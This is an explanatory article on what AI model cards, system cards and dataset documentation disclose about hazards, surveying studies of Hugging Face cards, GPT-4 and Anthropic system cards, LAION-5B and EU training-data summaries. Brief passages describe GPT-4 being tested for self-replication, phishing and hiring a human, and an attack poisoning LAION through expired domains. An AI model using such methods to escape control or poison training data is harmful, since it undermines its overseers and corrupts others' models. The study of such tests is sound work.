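# What AI Model Documentation Discloses About Hazards: The Empirical Evidence

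## The documents and how researchers measure what they disclose

When AI developers release a model, they commonly publish a document that explains what the model is for, how they tested it and what could go wrong when people use it. A model card is the short version. A system card is longer and covers the model as deployed, including its safeguards and the results of safety tests. Dataset documentation, which includes datasheets, dataset cards and training-data summaries, describes where data came from, what it contains and what risks it carries. The hazards range from biased output to help with building a weapon. The inventors of these formats had biased output in mind, and the formats still reflect that.

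### Datasheets and model cards

The datasheet is the older idea by a few months. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed it for the datasets on which developers train and test models. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest capacitor comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet is a set of questions in seven groups that follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. They opposed automating the answers because they hoped the questions would make a dataset's creators think about risks before collecting any data. Other people could use the answers to decide whether the dataset suited their purpose.

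An early draft of the questions had a section on legal and ethical considerations. When Gebru and colleagues took the draft to product teams at two large US technology companies, they found that teams tended to avoid these questions when they were grouped together. So they dropped the section and spread its questions across the other sections.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one to two pages to accompany every released model, with a separate section on ethics near the end. The proposal responded to cases such as commercial face recognition systems that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, which came to light only after companies had put the systems into use. Model cards therefore report performance separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and sex. In the sample card for a smile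 detector, this breakdown shows that the model often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. The paper lists seven kinds of reader, including software developers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who may want a remedy.

The template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Hazards come up mainly in the ethical considerations section, under a prompt headed "Risks and harms", where Mitchell and colleagues ask the author to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. An author who cannot determine these may note that the risks "were considered but remain unknown".

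The original model card guidance is probably enough for a smile detector, which has one use and cannot help anyone plan a chemical attack. General-purpose language models have no fixed list of uses, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) points out that the guidance predates them and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) suggests that published cards contain little about ethics partly because the template introduced the subject as a vague concept at the end of the document.

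Mitchell and colleagues intended the model card for a model that had already passed a careful review of its benefits and risks. The card was meant to inform users after the decision to release the model, not to provide the evidence for that decision. Readers now look for that evidence in the card's successors.

### How system cards came to report dangerous capabilities

The system card was originally quite different from the documents that now have that name. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, a short paper from Meta, Procope, Cheema and colleagues proposed it for products such as a social media feed, where several models, some ordinary software and human reviewers together determine what a user sees. Because a card for each model would not explain the result, their system card has a diagram of the whole system, links to the card of each model inside it, and a walkthrough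 with an example input. It does not include tests for weapons knowledge. They worried that a detailed description could help attackers, and considered giving different readers different levels of access. The same problem is more serious when the documentation covers pathogens.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes how more than 50 experts tested the model before release. Some of them examined whether it could give useful information to people seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. They could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and many of its answers were too vague to use. Other experts tested the model's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to operate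 without human control.

Outsiders had little information about the weapons tests beyond what OpenAI published. *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023) drew on OpenAI's own three-page section to describe them. The testers had worked with versions of the model that OpenAI never released to the public.

The documents have since grown much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to 210 pages, over a hundred times the length that Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and the models' tendency to misbehave. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself (first-party evaluations) and commissioned others from third parties, including the AI safety researchers at METR. The card for the next version,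 which Mowshowitz reviewed chapter by chapter in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), covers much the same ground. A system card no longer implies a general release, since Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview after deciding not to make that model generally available.

AI model documentation has no standard format, and a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards, Google published model cards, and Microsoft published "Transparency Notes" that served a similar purpose. Meta had 22 system cards, which were closer to its original idea of a system card and covered matters such as how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. "Model report" is a convenient name for any document in which a leading developer reports safety tests of a specific model.

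### What the tests involve

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help with severe harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack, or could escape human control. The GPT-4 card describes one of the earliest public examples, in which the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. The testers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. They gave it tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring a human worker through the website TaskRabbit. GPT-4 was ineffective at the overall task, and OpenAI concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself.

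The program and the prompts are forms of elicitation, which is everything testers do to bring out a model's full ability, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training on the task). Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The Center could not fine-tune GPT-4 and did not have the final version, which had a longer memory for text and solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI disclosed all this and added that a reliable judgement would need tests of the final model with fine-tuning, so readers can judge how far to rely on the "probably".

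Some developers state a rule-out threshold in advance, a test result below which they will conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, a developer might decide that a model scoring under 40% on a set of laboratory questions cannot give meaningful help with a pathogen. If the model scores 35%, the developer rules the danger out. But if better prompting would have raised the score to 50%, that conclusion is unjustified, even though the developer reported the 35% honestly. A score of 50% would show only that this test cannot rule the danger out, not that the model is dangerous.

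Results near a threshold can be hard to interpret. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated, meaning it was too easy to distinguish between strong models, and because the targets were simulated people. Both reservations are sensible, but they would apply to any score on the test.

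The meaning of a test result also depends on which version of the model the testers used. Pre-mitigation results come from the model without its safeguards and describe what happens if the safeguards fail or someone removes them. Removal is a real possibility with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Post-mitigation results come from the model with its safeguards and describe what ordinary users will encounter. The GPT-4 card has examples of both, labeled GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch.

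Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in its summary as having "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1, but in its account of methods as having none. The difference matters to a reader trying to decide whether a given figure is a pre-mitigation result.

Developers use test results to make decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defines two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. California's SB 53 now makes part of this reporting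 compulsory by requiring a transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model.

### Four questions about one sentence

A model card might say "the model may generate harmful content". This example is invented, but OpenAI wrote something similar about GPT-4. Whether it counts as good disclosure depends on which of four questions one asks, and studies of these documents often fail to distinguish them.

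Completeness is whether a card mentions a topic, and it is the easiest property to measure. The invented sentence does mention the topic, and a program searching for the word "harm" or a person with a checklist will find it. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten real model cards with a list of 43 ethical requirements and recorded a 1 where a requirement was present and a 0 where it was absent. The invented sentence could well earn a 1 under a scheme like this.

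A disclosure is sufficient if it gives a reader enough detail to judge the risk. The sentence fails this test because "harmful" could mean an insult or a recipe for a toxin. The reader also does not learn how often the model produces such content, what elicitation was used, whether safeguards were in place, or whether a search engine would have supplied the same thing. STREAM, a reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests, calls for these kinds of detail.

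A safety score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what it measures. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a standard form from the published evaluations of several models. For one version of OLMo 2, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, they could enter a safety score of 80.6 and the name of the benchmark, but no metric, so a reader cannot tell whether the score is good. For a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the safety part of the form stayed empty.

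Verifiability is whether an outsider could check a claim. The invented sentence does rather well on this measure, because a single harmful answer confirms it if the model is public. But no outsider could ever refute it, because "may" is compatible with any number of harmless answers. Verifiability starts to matter when a developer commits to something. If the card instead gave a figure, such as safeguards blocking 99% of requests for help with weapons, an outsider would need the requests, the rule for scoring the answers and access to the same version of the model to check it.

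The invented sentence is almost certainly true, as it would be of nearly any language model. It therefore passes on mention, truth and, to some extent, verifiability, but tells the reader almost nothing. The 99% figure, by contrast, could be detailed but impossible to check, with a real chance of being wrong. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it. Gebru and colleagues likewise did not intend a datasheet to prove what a dataset contains.

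### What each kind of study can find out

Researchers have studied the documents in six main ways, including automated counts, indicator scoring and close reading. An automated count uses software to measure how often authors fill in a section or mention a topic across a large collection. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), for example, covered about 32,000 cards. In indicator scoring, experts mark each company against a fixed list of items. This also measures whether a topic is mentioned and, if the items are demanding enough, whether the disclosure is sufficient. In close reading, researchers follow the argument of a few documents from test to conclusion, which is the best way to find out whether a developer has said enough to support its conclusions.

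Only retesting, in which outsiders run tests on the model themselves, directly checks whether a reported result is true, and it requires access to the model. An audit of releases addresses a more basic question, whether any documentation was available when the public got the model, by comparing the dates of models with the dates of their documents. Finally, an intervention changes something about the documentation and measures how people respond. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) examined whether nudges change what authors write, while *What's documented in AI?* also measured the effect of model cards on downloads and found that it was moderate.

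## Automated counts across thousands of open-model cards

Nearly all the automated counts use Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Each model has its own page, and the model card is the text, if any, that the publisher writes there. Hugging Face offers a template with headings such as training, evaluation, uses and limitations, but publishers can leave any of it blank. Publishers include Google and Meta, but most are individuals. The counts are therefore good evidence of how hobbyists and small teams document their models, but much weaker evidence about the companies that build the most capable models, since most of those models are not available for download.

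### The cards of 2022

*What's documented in AI?*, the usual reference point, describes Hugging Face as of October 1, 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. The site then had 74,970 models. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers wrote software that sorted the cards' text into standard sections by looking for characteristic words in the headings and body. A mention of CO2, for example, put a passage under environmental impact. The most common section was training, which was filled in on 74.3% of cards. Only 17.4% of cards had anything on limitations, and 15.4% had anything on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation.

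The sections that were filled in often had little to do with hazards. The researchers used topic modelling, which groups similar sentences automatically, to identify their topics. About 30% of the limitations sections discussed the training data. About 27% discussed the model itself, sometimes its social biases and sometimes only the longest text it could process. Of the sections on uses, 8% mentioned misuse or other unsuitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to break down results by groups of people, but evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set.

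Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 got it automatically from a tool that also trained the model. This is an improvement for carbon emissions, because the tool tracks them, but automatic text about risks was a bigger problem.

### Blank templates

By July 2024 the site had grown tenfold, to 765,973 models, 461,181 of them with cards. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched these cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse, safety and similar subjects, and found at least one in 64,116 cards, or 14%. The same search found one in 17% of the 2022 cards, so the share appeared to have changed little.

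They then looked at what the sections contained. In 52,983 of them, the author had left the template's request for information unchanged, and most of the other empty ones only referred the reader to another card. That left 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total, with any information about risk.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, found almost the same figure using a different method. In June 2024 they examined 456,545 models that a person could use directly. They scanned the cards with a tool from Hugging Face's ethics team and deleted stock phrases such as "More information needed" before counting. They found an evaluation for 15.9% of the models and information on risks, bias or limitations for 2.2%. About 0.1% had both, plus a figure for carbon emissions.

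So one team reports that 14% of cards have a risk section, and another that 2.2% of models come with risk information, for the same website in the same summer. Some arithmetic reconciles them:

- Rao and colleagues found 64,116 cards with a risk section. Subtracting the 54,448 that had no substance leaves 9,668.
- Chakraborti and colleagues found risk information for 2.2% of 456,545 models, which is about 10,000.

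Two teams using different software found nearly the same number of models with real risk information. Their percentages match partly by luck, because Rao and colleagues divided by the number of cards, Chakraborti and colleagues divided by the number of usable models, with or without a card, and those two totals are close. Dividing the 9,668 by the total number of models on the site gives only 1.3%.

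Excluding the blank templates also reveals a steeper decline in the share of cards with risk information, from about 13% in 2022 to about 2% in 2024 instead of from 17% to 14%. Chakraborti and colleagues contrast their 2.2% with the 17.4% from 2022 and point out that they removed placeholder text. Removing it from the 2022 cards would have made little difference, because Rao and colleagues found only 367 risk sections without substance when they went back to those cards. That leaves 4,179 cards with real information, or 13% of the total. (Their table implies a thousand more, which would make it 16%.) By 2024 the number of such cards had more than doubled, but the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

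Card writers had also copied much of what remained, since the 9,668 cards contained only 2,672 different texts. A companion paper, *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), reports that 96% of the cards that mention risks copy their text from a small set of other cards. That figure somewhat overstates how often warnings are copied, because most of the 96% are blank templates. Rao and colleagues suspect that many copies come from people who adapted an existing model and kept its risk section. This can be reasonable, because someone who fine-tunes Meta's Llama for a new task probably passes on Llama's biases, and the original warning still applies. But fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, and a copied risk section will not cover that.

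The risks that authors did describe were mostly those the inventors of the model card had in mind. Of 37,401 mentions, 44% concerned discrimination and toxic output, and 37% concerned failures and poor performance. Misuse made up only 4%, compared with 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI going wrong. News reports are not a representative sample of harm, but a gap this large suggests that authors think more readily about how their model might fail than about how someone might misuse it. Authors who do mention misuse can be vague about it, as in the entry for one video model, which reads only "outputs realistic faces".

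### Which models come with risk information

Chakraborti and colleagues also examined whether developers who test their models are more likely to disclose risks. They narrowed the sample to 7,092 models whose size and training data were public. (The abstract has 7,902, apparently by mistake.) About 23% of these had an evaluation and 7.9% had risk information. After adjusting for differences such as team size and popularity, the odds of having risk information were 2.5 times as high for models with an evaluation.

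Cards that gave a figure for carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of reporting risks, a much stronger association than the one for testing. Measuring emissions does not reveal a model's biases, so the pattern more likely reflects how conscientiously developers fill in their cards than whether testing uncovered risks. The study found no significant difference in risk reporting between subject areas, including medicine and law.

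A later count, using a different kind of document, shows the same clustering. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, licence and known limitations. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate one for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool puts the information it finds on a model's page into standard fields. The safety risk field had an entry for 9.76% of models, and the technical limitations field for 16.74%. Safety risk entries were present for 28.6% of models with a licence, a named dataset and a linked research paper, compared with 1.3% of models with none of the three.

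Models that score higher on benchmarks may be less likely to come with risk information. Of Chakraborti's 7,092 models, 789 had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average score on six benchmarks. Among these, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with roughly half the odds of having risk information. Chakraborti and colleagues take this as a sign that competition for rank distracts developers from risk. They may be right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because only about 69 of the 789 models had any risk information, and the regression used 24 variables to explain which ones did.

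### A keyword is not a test result

Widely downloaded models can do more damage than obscure ones, so they deserve separate attention. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, analysed the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card (99.6%). The researchers found what they call safety-specific fields for 376 models (75.2%). The only method they describe for measuring safety content is a keyword search, so this is probably the share of models with at least one match. Only 106 cards (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model.

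The keyword search used a set of words for each risk category in a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The cards of 256 models contained at least one keyword for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. Only information security keywords appeared in more, with 288. Harmful bias came third, with 183.

The word "capabilities" may account for much of the lead of the two top categories, CBRN risks and information security. In the appendix, the keywords for CBRN risks include "nuclear" and "weapon", but also any word that begins with "danger" or "capabilit", so a card with the sentence "this model has strong multilingual capabilities" counts as a hit. The list for information security also includes "capabilities", along with "availability" and "integrity". The figures therefore don't show that more than half of the most popular open models come with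 some discussion of weapons of mass destruction, or that more cards discuss such weapons than bias. Either result would be surprising, given how rarely misuse of any kind was mentioned in Rao's sample.

A better list of keywords would help only somewhat, because counting keywords cannot show whether a card gives a score, the elicitation method behind it or anything to compare it with. One card might state that the developer trained the model on biology papers, and another that nobody has tested it for chemical hazards. Both contain a keyword, and the second is relevant, but neither reports a test result. The 256 is best treated as a rough upper limit on the number of cards that discuss CBRN hazards, and it does not show how many developers tested for them.

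Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections rely on general disclaimers and leave out how the model was tested, what failures were found, and which kinds of attack defeat its safeguards. They propose a "safety card" template that would include this information.

One of the most informative tests of an open-weight model is whether someone can remove its safeguards by further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) examined the documentation of a set of open-weight models and found tests of tampering for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI had described those tests in a separate paper, so a search of the model card alone could easily miss them. Keyword counts can therefore miss tests that developers published elsewhere, and they can also include cards that mention a keyword but contain no tests.

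Chae and colleagues also compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its card, which they used as a measure of depth. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts (R² below 0.01). *What's documented in AI?*, by contrast, found that the 100 most downloaded models had much fuller cards than the rest. Both findings can be true because models in the top 500 tend to have fuller cards than the hundreds of thousands below them, while popularity makes little difference within the top 500. The developer's identity predicted keyword counts better. Cards from Meta and Google had many keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

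The number of keywords also depends on the length of the card, and length is a crude measure of quality. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that card length was one of the features popular Hugging Face models often had in common, but acknowledged that its measure could not distinguish a card that is merely long from one that explains the model's limitations.

### Language models as graders

A language model can take context into account, so it should not mistake "multilingual capabilities" for a discussion of nerve gas. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used language models to grade the documentation of 50 models. It first examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even licences appeared under eight, so a program that looks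 for one particular heading will miss most of the relevant information.

The scorecard gives 25 points out of 100 to safety evaluation, 20 to critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 15 to training data. The remaining 40 cover topics such as intended use and technical details. For each item, software searches the web for public documents about the model. Three language models then independently label the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority label is used. Grading all 50 models cost less than $3.

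xAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest losses were for deceptive behaviour (148 points across the 50 models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these items is worth four points, so the most that 50 models could lose on any one of them is 200. The developers therefore missed 74% of the available points on deception, 62% on hallucinations and 58% on child safety.

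The 80% measures how much of a weighted list of topics a company's documents cover. It is not a safety grade, so a company can score 80% even if its tests are poor or their results are alarming. Some of the weights are odd. The results of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, are worth one point, the same as the name of the organisation that developed the model.

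A label of "absent" can also be wrong, because it means only that the search did not find the information, which the developer may still have published. A majority vote protects against a slip by one grader, but if the search misses a 200-page system card, all three graders will make the same mistake. The method used by Mamirov and colleagues shares this problem with keyword counts, even though its graders interpret the text they are given.

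### How many claims have support

A card can discuss a risk in detail without offering evidence, so Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated the support for individual claims on a three-point scale. It covered 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 Hugging Face cards and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford University's public programme for testing language models. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% had no support. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported, 45.6% in between and 28.1% unsupported.

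These figures measure verifiability, which the other counts do not, but they are less precise. The margin of error on the overall 38.1% is nearly five points either way, and it must be wider for safety claims, which are only some of the 412. The share may be even lower for model cards alone, because HELM's reports come from outside testers who publish their methods. The 26.3% is also a share of the claims that developers chose to make, so cards with no safety claims do not affect it. The earlier counts suggest that most Hugging Face cards make no such claims.

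### Why the rates disagree

Depending on the study, the share of open models with documentation of risks or safety is anywhere from 2% to 75%.

| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, 2024 | Risk section with real content | 2.1% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, 2024 | Risk text other than placeholders | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Entry in the safety risk field | 9.76% |
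| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, 2024 | Any risk section | 14% |
| *What's documented in AI?* | 32,111 cards, 2022 | Any text on limitations | 17.4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Safety evaluation at least mentioned | about 65% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the samples. Individuals published about 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues examined, and few of those models were ever used in an application. The top 500 include many models from established developers. The 100 cards in the *AI Transparency Atlas* cannot be typical of the site either, because more than 90% of them had evaluation metrics, whereas in the two large counts, only about 15% had an evaluation. Documentation for well-known models usually includes some text about safety, but most models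 on the site have none.

The rate also depends on whether it is calculated per card, per model or per download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined about two million Hugging Face models and found that 67% had a card, with a median length of 238 words. If 14% of cards have a risk section and a third of models have no card, about 9% of models have a risk section. Weighting by downloads would raise that figure, because popular models are more likely to have cards. A rate per card describes how authors fill in their cards, while a rate weighted by downloads is closer to what users encounter.

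In the bills of materials, the fields for intended use, ethical considerations and performance metrics were empty for all 97,940 models. The tool must have missed some of this information, because the card for Stable Diffusion v1.4, a well-known image generator, has sections on intended use, misuse, limitations and bias, as *Learning From the Best* describes, and a model that popular was almost certainly in the sample. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the tool's extraction may affect which fields have entries.

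The same tool also counted placeholder text as content. Its description field had an entry for 99.99% of models, but only 211 (0.22%) were meaningful descriptions. The 9.76% figure for safety risks could therefore be too low, because the tool misses risk sections, or too high, because some of the entries are empty phrases.

Checking the software's accuracy requires people to read a sample of cards and compare what they find with its output. Rao and colleagues did this for 50 cards, and the software agreed with the human readers 90% of the time. Erfan and colleagues checked a sample of 100 bills of materials, but they compared their records with the tool's own score reports. That check can catch errors in copying the scores, but not a risk section that the tool missed.

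## What dataset documentation says about harmful content and risk

Many of a model's hazards come from its training data, which a model card may barely describe. A dataset can be hazardous in four main ways. It can contain illegal or abusive material, such as sexual images of children. It can contain personal data, such as medical photographs, that a model might reproduce. An attacker can plant poisoned examples in it that make a model trained on them misbehave in a way the attacker has chosen. It can also contain technical knowledge, such as methods for making a virus spread more easily, that could give a model a dangerous ability.

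The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 has questions that touch on all four, some of them only slightly.

| Hazard | Closest datasheet questions | What an honest answer can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or abusive material | Might the data offend, threaten or distress someone who views it? | Whether the material is illegal, and how much there is |
| Personal data | Could someone identify individuals from the data? Did those people consent? | People the creators do not know are in the dataset |
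| Poisoned examples | Does the data contain errors or noise? Does it rely on outside resources, such as links? | Anything an attacker has hidden well |
| Dangerous technical knowledge | Do export controls apply? Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? | Lawful material that a model could put to dangerous use |

None of the documentation questions is directly about dangerous knowledge. Many countries control the export of technical data about weapons, but researchers can usually publish a virology paper without such restrictions. The creators of a large collection of biology papers could therefore answer every question truthfully without warning anyone about any dangerous knowledge it contains.

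### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and its equivalent of the datasheet is the dataset card. The card's template has a section called "Considerations for Using the Data", where authors can describe biases, limitations and effects on society.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang and Liang, 2024) analysed all 7,433 dataset cards then on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% of cards had text in every recommended section, compared with 7.9% among datasets with no downloads. The considerations section made up 2.1% of all the text, the smallest share of any section. This is a share of the words, so it does not show how many cards had anything in that section.

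*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports how often sections of dataset cards were filled in. Only 9% of cards had full or partial content under considerations, compared with 68% for the dataset description. Only 18% identified the source of the data. The missing sources matter at least as much as the missing warnings, because a reader who does not know where a dataset came from cannot judge whether it might contain stolen photographs or planted text.

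Both studies are about three years old and measured only how complete the documentation was. But the datasets were public, so a reader who distrusted a card could download the data and check. LAION-5B, the best-known case, shows how much access to the data matters.

### LAION-5B

In March 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. Stable Diffusion's developers trained the image generator on parts of the list. In the datasheet accompanying the dataset's paper (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), LAION acknowledged sexually explicit, racist and abusive content. It advised against using the dataset for finished commercial products, and for each link it supplied an automatic estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. Few dataset cards on Hugging Face contained anything comparable.

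In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Thiel began with links that LAION's classifier had rated as almost certainly unsafe, and had the images checked against databases of known abuse material. He found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008.

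That is about one suspected image in every 1.8 million. A random check of 10,000 images would almost certainly have found none, so LAION could have filled in its datasheet carefully and still not known. LAION accurately warned about disturbing content, but did not warn that a downloaded copy of the images would be illegal to possess. To find that out, Thiel needed the full list of links and help from organisations with access to restricted databases. LAION's safety scores also made the search much easier, which is a point in favour of detailed documentation.

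Outsiders found other hazards in the same family of datasets. In June 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that it had checked less than 0.0001% of the images in LAION-5B and found links to identifiable photographs of 170 Brazilian children. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an attacker could buy expired web domains and replace the images there. They calculated that for $60, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. The datasheet question about outside resources is relevant, but an answer such as "yes, the dataset consists of links" would not alert most readers to this danger.

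LAION withdrew the dataset when Thiel's report came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and other partners. The cleaning did not change models already trained on the original. Thiel had recommended that distributors stop offering models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked added safety measures.

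### Filtering out weapons-related material

Removing lawful science from training data is a harder decision than removing illegal images, because the papers that might help someone make a pathogen also help a model assist medical researchers. Developers' disclosures about this kind of filtering tend to be brief. In the 2023 GPT-4 system card, OpenAI reported filtering erotic text out of the training data. In the August 2025 card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, it reported filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge as well, using filters it had originally built for GPT-4o. It did not report how much the filters removed or how the models would have performed without them.

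The most direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train one model on the filtered data and another on all the data. This is very expensive for a leading model, so the published comparisons come from experiments. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), from Anthropic, describes removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The experiment does not show what Anthropic removed from the training data of any released Claude model.

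O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained a stronger result in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat text. This resistance matters most for open-weight models. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

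These experiments make it plausible that OpenAI's filter did some good, but they cannot show how much, because filters differ in what they catch and the gpt-oss card has no figures for OpenAI's.

### The EU's summary of training content

The companies that build the most capable models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot examine GPT-6's data as Thiel examined LAION-5B. Two recent laws require these companies to at least describe the data. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must fill in.

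For each type of data, such as text or images, the provider ticks one of three size bands. It names the large public datasets it used and lists the 10% of crawled web domains that supplied the most content, though small companies can list fewer. It also indicates whether it trained on user data or on the output of other models. It can withhold the proportions of the mixture and most details of licensed data. The size bands are too broad to distinguish leading models from small ones. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* found GPT-5.5 in the same band for text, over 10 trillion tokens, as a Hugging Face model with only 3 billion parameters.

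The European Commission's form covers harmful content mainly in one box near the end, where the provider describes in general terms its measures to remove illegal content. The instructions mention child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work. They exclude "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. Since most dangerous technical knowledge is lawful, a provider could complete the form properly without mentioning whether it had filtered out pathogen research. The form also has no field for data poisoning. The Commission's stated aims include helping researchers evaluate the risks and harms associated with the data, but it designed most of the form for copyright holders and people whose personal data companies have used.

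The obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search found four from smaller developers, plus a Microsoft document for its Phi-4 model that resembled the form.

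They scored these five documents on 242 items and used the results to grade transparency and usefulness. Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest for transparency at 92.9%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33.3%. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. Two of the three researchers work at the lab, which is part of Trinity College Dublin. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one and lack it. All six companies that had published nothing in January are now on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly get a C or C+ for transparency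 and a D+ for usefulness. The lab found no official training data summary for one of the 46 models, gpt-oss, although its model card mentions a biosecurity filter.

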